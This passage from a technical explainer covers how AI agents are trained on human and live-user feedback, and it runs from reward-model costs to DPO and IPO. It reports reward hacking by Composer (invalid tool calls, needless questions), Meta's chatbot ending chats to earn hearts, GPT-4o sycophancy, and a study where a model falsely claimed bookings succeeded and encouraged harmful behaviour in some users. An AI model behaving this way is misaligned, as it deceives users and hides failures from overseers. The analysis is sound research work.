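so any error in the reward $r$ ends up in an exponent. OpenAI's 2019 team scaled its rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. If the reward model overrates one kind of output by half a standard deviation, the best policy under this formula makes that kind $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely, relative to equally good outputs with correct scores. Something that appeared once in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs would then make up about 13%. Labellers would hardly have seen it in the original data. Real runs stop short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

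Bai and colleagues tested how long a reward model stays useful by fitting separate models to two halves of their comparisons. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem, because both models learned from the same kind of outputs and may make the same errors.

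With weekly batches, labels age for up to a week before new ones arrive. An agent's entire training run could fit within that week. The example run of 1,000 updates ends after four and a half days, before the next batch of labels arrives.

### How long a trajectory takes to judge

Meta's annotators compared responses of about 200 tokens, but an agent's trajectory can contain hundreds of commands or screenshots. The time people need to judge a trajectory depends heavily on what they have to look for.

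In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers checked a model's report on where an industrial agent had made something up. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), people also checked only the errors that a judge model had flagged. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a contractor checked whether recordings of computer use satisfied an instruction. *TRAIL*'s annotators (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had to find and classify every error themselves. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work, such as spreadsheets and slides, rather than trajectories.

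| Source | What people judged | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* | A model's report on an industrial agent | 8–12 minutes |
| Lù and colleagues | One recording against one instruction | 15 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Flagged errors in customer service | 20 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Flagged errors in data analysis code | 30 minutes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Two or more finished pieces of work | Over an hour |
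| Deshpande and colleagues | Every error in a software task | About 2 hours |

Ten minutes per trajectory is thus an optimistic assumption. The example run produces 128,000 trajectories, and judging all of them would take

$$128{,}000 \times \tfrac{10}{60} \approx 21{,}300 \text{ hours,}$$

or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. To keep up with the run, about 200 people would have to be reading at any given moment, day and night. At an assumed $50 an hour, their judgments would cost about $1.07 million, compared with about $10,000 for the GPUs at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. At two hours per trajectory, the total rises to 256,000 hours.

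Hiring enough people to review a whole batch at once doesn't remove the delay either. If 128 reviewers each review one trajectory as soon as a batch is ready, each update still takes ten minutes longer, and the run takes more than 11 days instead of four and a half.

A reward model reduces the labeling to a manageable amount. At the 2019 ratio of one label for every 33 outputs, people would judge 3,840 trajectories in 640 hours. That may not be enough labels. OpenAI's stylistic tasks needed about 5,000 for continuations of 24 tokens, and a single verdict on a hundred-step trajectory leaves much more to infer. Developers can make better use of labeling time by showing people the most informative trajectories, or they can collect reactions from ordinary users instead.

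The reviewers also need to understand the work they are judging. A crowdworker can tell which chatbot answer is friendlier, but may not know whether a change to a date comparison will break a monthly report. Pisupati and colleagues used three data scientists as reviewers, each with more than ten years' experience.

### Faults that reviewers miss

Spending longer on a judgment doesn't guarantee that it will be right. Lù and colleagues asked people to record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, then swapped the instructions so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon early on. The remaining steps, including recolouring and exporting the logo, go as requested, so the result looks finished. In another, the task appears complete, but the person has also published a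 list of changes that nobody asked for.

Even the correct recordings, those paired with their own instructions, were hard to judge. The benchmark excludes 327 of these 850 because reviewers' concerns about them could not be resolved. The recordings showed people doing tasks they had written instructions for, so an agent's runs may well be harder to confirm as correct.

Automatic judges are cheaper, but they also make mistakes. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5 running as an agent that could inspect the recording, accepted 72% of the correct recordings and rejected 90% of the wrong ones. Rewards based on its verdicts would still favour good work on average. But the wrong recordings it accepts are probably not a random sample of all the wrong ones, so a policy trained against such a judge could learn to make the mistakes it misses.

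People agree fairly well on whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students marked each item on a checklist as passed or failed, and pairs of them agreed on full completion for 89% to 99% of trajectories, depending on the agent. People agree much less on where a failed run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues asked computer science students to find the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Two annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs chose steps that were more than 20 steps apart. In half of the trajectories, at least 48 more steps followed the error.

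People can reliably judge only the run as a whole, but for credit assignment it would be most useful to know which action to discourage. Labelling individual steps also costs more. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes fully manual labels as too expensive for its 63,000 steps, so a model drafted the labels and two people checked each failed run. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.78 and 0.94. Some of that agreement may come from the model, because both people started from the same draft.

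A successful run can hide problems too. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling individual steps, gives the example of a system that answered correctly after eight wasted rounds of searching.

### Comparing runs or scoring them

People usually find it easier to compare short outputs than to score them. OpenAI's 2019 team started with ratings from 1 to 10 but abandoned them. Two careful workers could use the scale differently, and scores often clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as workers got used to the changing outputs, a particular problem when labels are collected over weeks. In a comparison, the same person judges both outputs at the same time, so any tendency to be generous applies to both. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

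Showing several outputs together also saved reading time. The posts could be 500 tokens long and the summaries were at most 75, so a worker who had read the post could judge four summaries with little extra effort. With agents, the request may be one sentence long and each run may have a hundred steps, so comparing two runs takes almost twice as long as judging one. At ten minutes per run, ranking a GRPO group of eight would take about 80 minutes, and the reader may have forgotten the first run by the end.

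Comparisons become less reliable when each run succeeds at something different. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the date-range bug. Run A fixes the export page but breaks the monthly report. Run B leaves the bug in place but explains its cause correctly. Run C fixes everything but overwrites the user's unsaved work. From best to worst, one reviewer ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives each run a single score, so it can't represent this cycle. Its best fit gives all three runs the same score, so the policy gets no signal from the nine pairwise judgments about which run to favor.

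More labels wouldn't help, because the reviewers disagree about what matters. The 2019 study found the same difficulty with summaries, where workers had to weigh accuracy against grammar and coverage. In *GDPval*, which tests professional work, experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. Among the leading models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

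### Asking smaller questions

The 2019 team suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Reviewers who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real. Checklists apply the same idea to agents by asking yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the export include the last day?" and "Did the run change any unrelated files?" A developer can decide separately how much each answer counts.

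Asking people to check a model's criticisms is another way to divide the work. Pisupati and colleagues found that their three annotators agreed well about flagged errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect). The best judge model correctly located about 88% of the errors it flagged and correctly explained about 65%. But nobody reviewed unflagged trajectories, so these figures don't measure how many errors the models missed.

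Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, divide up the human's work before the agent starts. Their test case is someone who wants a website but can't write a professional specification for it. The system turns the request into a tree of topics, such as core functions and business rules. For each topic, it asks the user to pick or rank a few options, or answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, it summarises the answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them. A model then writes the specification.

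The researchers scored each specification by the share of a target document's requirements that it met. Only the user could see the target document. In 37 test cases, one language model played the user and another scored the specifications.

| Model writing the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
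| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the Gemini result compared with free-form conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the better alternative in each row, the tree gained 33%, 4% and 19%. The only test with a real user involved one person and ten cases. Scores rose as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

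Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, using a reward that fell each time the answer was "don't care". The training was online in the sense that it used new answers as they arrived, but these came from a model imitating users. The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. It reached 0.559 when the reward also included a comparison with the target document, which a real user wouldn't have.

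Writing a specification with the user could save time in training because eight attempts at a task can share it. The example run covers 16 tasks per update, or 16,000 in all if none repeats. At ten minutes each, their specifications would take about 2,700 hours to write, an eighth of the time needed to judge every trajectory. A judge would still have to check each attempt. An automatic one could look for the missing triangle if the specification mentioned it, but the specification would cover the unwanted publication only if the user had thought to forbid it.

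## Training on the reactions of live users

People judge a deployed agent's work as they use it. A programmer might keep the agent's edit, delete it, or reply that a bug remains. By recording these reactions, the agent's developer gets human feedback on the newest model without paying labellers. The developer also doesn't need to build a sandbox, because the user's own project is the environment. Such training can be online in all three senses, with fresh samples, fresh human judgments and live interaction.

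Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains two models this way. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and Composer is a coding agent.

### Tab: when to show a suggestion

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab should suggest nothing when the code gives no indication of what the programmer will do next.

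GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, used a separate filter for this in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained the suggestion model itself instead. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

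$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance, $p$, is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows only suggestions with at least that chance. Rewards of $1-c$ for an accepted suggestion and $-c$ for a rejected one would set the threshold at $c$. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

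A programmer reaches a particular state of the code once and reacts to one suggestion, so there is no group of attempts for GRPO to compare. Noise in the reactions has to average out over many users instead. The policy gradient also needs samples from the current policy, and users can react to a new model only after it is released. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next step. A two-hour cycle covers about 33 million requests, a thousand times the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, although many requests lead to no suggestion.

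The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That was the aim, but the result doesn't show that Tab became better at predicting edits.

### Composer: feedback on an agent's work

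Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor added training on live use.

Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the checkpoint to users. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training even harder and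 more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, messages from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Still, a lasting edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to work with the result.

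The code that users end up with can also show the model what it should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this code to train a code completion model at Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that text, the software takes whatever code now lies between the two recorded passages. A second language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and the completion model learns to produce the trimmed version. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

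Echo trains the model to imitate the programmer's final code, so it doesn't need samples from the current policy. The final code provides an answer to imitate, whereas users who click accept or reject only rate the model's suggestion. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as ground truth, which is too generous because programmers also leave bugs in their code.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

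Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Training did not directly reward the broken calls, because they were discarded and contributed no gradient. But valid attempts at a hard task mostly failed, so training made them less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, the broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Discarding timed-out attempts in a sandbox carries the same risk, because a policy could learn to run out of time on tasks it usually fails.

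The second loophole was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking for clarification instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept pushing the model towards asking. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

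Tab's simplified reward shows how this can happen. A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, so Tab does better by showing nothing. If a coding agent had the same reward and received zero for asking a question, it would ask one whenever its edit had less than a 25% chance of success, even if the request was clear. The reward is meant to make Tab avoid doubtful cases, but a coding agent that avoids them leaves the user's requested work undone.

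### What Cursor has that most developers lack

Cursor's method depends first on traffic. Suppose users keep 80% of an agent's edits, and a new version raises this by 2.28%, to about 81.8%. An A/B test needs about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with many users can collect those quickly, but a single programmer who receives 30 edits a day would need 16 months.

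Reactions must also arrive soon. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work on longer tasks in the background and users check in only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Judging only the complete result makes credit assignment harder, however, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, a later model, Cursor therefore inserted written hints at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools were available. A copy of the model that is given the hint becomes less likely to choose the wrong tool, and it serves as a teacher. Training then moves Composer's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

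The developer also needs to deploy checkpoints quickly and test each one before release. A five-hour cycle can produce four or five releases a day, so these tests have to be automatic. Finally, mistakes have to do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and undo most bad edits, but a user can't undo a sent email or a payment.

### One user, one attempt, one judgment

A small business that runs its own model for a few employees has little of this traffic. Its users give the agent a task, react to the result and move on. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called DEAL for this situation. It contains 2,200 office tasks and 2,000 AI research tasks, with 200 of each held back for the final test. A typical office task is to analyse spreadsheets on customer retention and produce a formatted workbook.

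The agent gets one attempt at each task. A language model plays the user, checks the agent's files against a rubric the agent can't see, and returns a score and a comment. If the agent doesn't deliver valid files, it scores zero. The tasks share files and skills, so an agent that learns from one task can do better on later ones.

The obvious approach is to train on each attempt and its score. But a comment that the workbook is missing a column doesn't give the model a better attempt to learn from. Tan and colleagues call this an exploration bottleneck. Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), lets the agent practise after the user has left:

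1. Before the live attempt, the system saves a snapshot of the files.
2. Once the user has reacted, and when the machine is free, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the snapshot.
3. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric based on the task, the live attempt and the user's feedback.
4. The frozen model scores each new attempt three times against the rubric, and the system takes the median.
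5. A GRPO-style update compares the seven attempts with one another.

That comparison excludes the live attempt and its score because the frozen model tends to give higher scores than the user. Suppose all eight attempts are equally good, but the user gives the live one 0.5 and the frozen model gives the others 0.7. If all eight were compared as one group, the live attempt would get an advantage of −2.65, and training would discourage it even though it was as good as the others. When only the seven practice attempts are compared, any increase in score that is the same for all of them cancels out.

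Errors that vary from attempt to attempt do not cancel. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of $K$ attempts is better on average than making one attempt if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } K] - \mathbb{E}[\text{one attempt}] > 2\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error in a score, after subtracting the error that all attempts share. If the best of seven attempts is on average 0.15 better than a single attempt, practice helps as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.075.

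Tan and colleagues tested SRE on Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and compared it with three other methods. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases as examples, EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills, and REINFORCE++ trains on the live attempts alone. They measured the gain during deployment as the average improvement over the untrained model on the live tasks.

| Method | Research: gain during deployment | Research: score on unseen tasks | Office: gain during deployment | Office: score on unseen tasks |
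|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Practice was most useful during deployment, when SRE gained almost twice as much as REINFORCE++ on research tasks. On unseen office tasks, SRE was only slightly ahead of CASCADE, which doesn't change the model's weights. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same.

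SRE still improved on the untrained model when 80% of the feedback was misleading, though the test lasted only 20 training steps. The rubric draws on the task and the live attempt as well as the feedback, so a bad comment spoils only part of it. But DEAL's simulated user checks every result against a rubric, which few real users would do. The method also needs a snapshot, which is easy to take of a folder of spreadsheets but not of a live booking site.

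Sometimes the developer can't run anything in the user's environment, for example because it is a private network. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead train on recordings of the agent's work there, without rewards. A model first reads the recordings and writes down general lessons, which the developer gives to a frozen copy of the model that serves as the teacher. At each point in a recording, the current model writes a new response without seeing the lessons, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The training samples therefore come from the current model, even though the developer never runs it in the user's environment. Each sample is only one turn long, because the developer can't determine how the environment would have responded.

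The user then uses the improved model, which produces new recordings. Over successive rounds, the model solved more puzzles in two text-based games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. By the third round, its responses in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. These games are far simpler than office work, and each round used at least 1,280 recorded games, much more than one person would produce in a week. The method also leaves a privacy problem, because the recordings contain whatever the agent saw.

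Each user gives so little feedback that the developer has to read each message carefully. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that one message can mix corrections, preferences and new requests. If a user says that an explanation contains a factual error, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests a poem, only the correction should change the model's default behaviour. The analogy suits some explanations, so a separate component learns when to add such refinements. The poem is a new task, unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

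### When users reward the wrong thing

Even a clear reaction can reward behaviour that doesn't serve the user. Meta tested training on one such reaction, the heart that users can add to a message in its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get hearts, and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. The training was online in that the policy wrote new responses, but the hearts came from earlier conversations.

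Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers then tested two trained versions against a baseline, with a million prompts for each.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes increased because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The reward model learned this correlation, and the policy began ending conversations early. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

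Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model gave some justified refusals low scores and was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. But this doesn't show that training for hearts benefits anyone, because people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return.

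OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

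Users in the A/B test before the release seemed to like the model. Most automatic tests looked good too, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted positively. Two days after the rollout, it was clear that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

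OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concluded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure and takes longer to observe. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the agent tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error usually led to a bad rating, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

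In another scenario, the chatbot advised people with problems such as substance abuse. Most of the simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a few gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged only them. The ratings from the other 98% did not prevent this, because a policy can behave differently in different contexts. An average over all users could therefore hide the harm almost completely.

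Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problem. The researchers acknowledge that some of their simulated users' reactions were unrealistic. The GPT-4o update later produced a milder form of the same problem with real users.

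### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that live training gives a model more to exploit than a simulation does, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with in live training, because real users need working code, whereas a simulation gives a model that cheats a higher score. They say developers can treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the system.

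Composer's history supports only part of this argument. Cursor discovered the needless questions because it was monitoring how often the model made edits, a measure separate from the reward, which encouraged the questions. Users' annoyance alone might not have produced this bug report. Jackson and colleagues add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want, but a reward that met this condition could not be hacked.

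In Meta's live test, users gave the most hearts to the version with the most obvious reward hacking, and the researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading its responses. The GPT-4o case is closer to Cursor's description, since user feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise its mistake within days. But by then the model had reached the public, and the results of the smaller test had been favourable.

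Code is a favourable case because programmers often discover bad work when a test fails or the application breaks. The customer with the false booking confirmation may not find out until the day of the flight. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how much it matters whether users notice bad work. Small models worked on simulated tasks by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction.

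In an online shop, the simulated users knew whether the agent had bought the right product, but many responded politely when it failed. After one unsuccessful search for shoes, the shopper thanked the agent warmly and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs collapsed after training on one to three such attempts on the first night, and their agents stopped buying anything.

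Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of five runs now stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model had about two attempts a day to learn from, compared with about 20 when it used the true outcomes. By day 60, the four runs had lost most of their gains. It is unclear whether the shortage of clear verdicts caused the decline.

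Judging users' reactions more accurately cannot help when users don't know what happened. In simulated customer service, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The judge understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, training on reactions reduced the share of test tasks that the larger of two models solved from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misleading reactions don't explain the whole decline. The difference between the two training methods was much clearer on airline tasks, with 35% solved after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on reactions.

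Cursor's reply is thus most convincing when users can check the result before they react. When they can't, Kongsilp suggests learning from what they do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, since people don't do these things out of politeness. But these signals can arrive after the model they concern has been replaced. If a user cancels three days after the conversation, a developer on Cursor's five-hour cycle will already have released about 14 newer checkpoints.

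## Learning from stored preference pairs

A cancellation three days after the conversation comes too late for an on-policy update. The developer can still use it to form a preference pair by marking that attempt as worse than another stored attempt at the same task. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs without generating new attempts. In its basic form, DPO is offline in all three senses.

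### How DPO does without a reward model

Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to people's verdicts and then searches for the policy that earns the most reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to fit the policy to the verdicts directly. They start from the usual KL-penalised objective, which for a single prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

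The best policy has the exponential form given earlier, here with its normalising term written out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

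Substituting this for $r$ in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens.

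DPO avoids the sum by using the reward equation in the other direction. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for some reward, and the equation gives that reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. Both belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big], \qquad \text{where } h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

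Putting this difference, the margin, into the usual loss for reward models gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward in this way, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, and shrinks towards zero once the policy ranks the chosen response well above the rejected one. In the researchers' tests, a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

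Unlike PPO, DPO does not generate text from the policy during training, score it with a separate reward model, or use a value model to predict future reward. DPO still needs the reference policy, but the developer can compute that policy's probabilities for the stored responses once and save them.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and every task called for a single response, so these results provide little evidence about agents.

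### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on a response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is zero before training, positive if training has made the response more likely, and negative if less likely. The table follows one pair with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Stage | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
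| Early | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Later | −5 | −12 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

In the early stage, the preferred response is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Later, the loss is lower still, but the preferred response has become 148 times less likely than at the start. The loss improved only because the probability of the rejected response fell even further.

Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair. Suppose the preferred patch for the date-range bug corrects the comparison, and the rejected patch changes it but breaks the monthly report. Training could make both patches less likely and make a third patch, which deletes the failing test, more likely. No stored pair includes that third patch, so the loss doesn't penalise it.

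*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, but catastrophic if it moves to responses with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement occurred even in training on a single prompt with one-token answers. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also fell sharply on test data, so the effect isn't confined to the training pairs.

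The loss and the margin don't show whether the log-probability of the preferred responses is falling, so developers need to track it as well. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on those responses directly counteracts the fall, but it also makes the policy copy any flaws they have.

### IPO: a margin with a target

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, and it approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, so the preferred response appears to win every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins has an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats, and no finite $\beta$ prevents the policy from moving toward that gap.

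Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to address this. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, IPO replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison against a fixed policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

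A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward can no longer overwhelm the KL penalty. The corresponding loss on stored pairs is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

A case with two responses shows where the target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from. Suppose $\mu$ produces each half the time, and people always prefer the first. The first response then wins 75% of its comparisons (half of those against itself and all of those against the other), and the second wins 25%. Dividing the 0.5 difference in reward by $\beta$ gives the gap in log-ratios under the best policy, $1/(2\beta)$.

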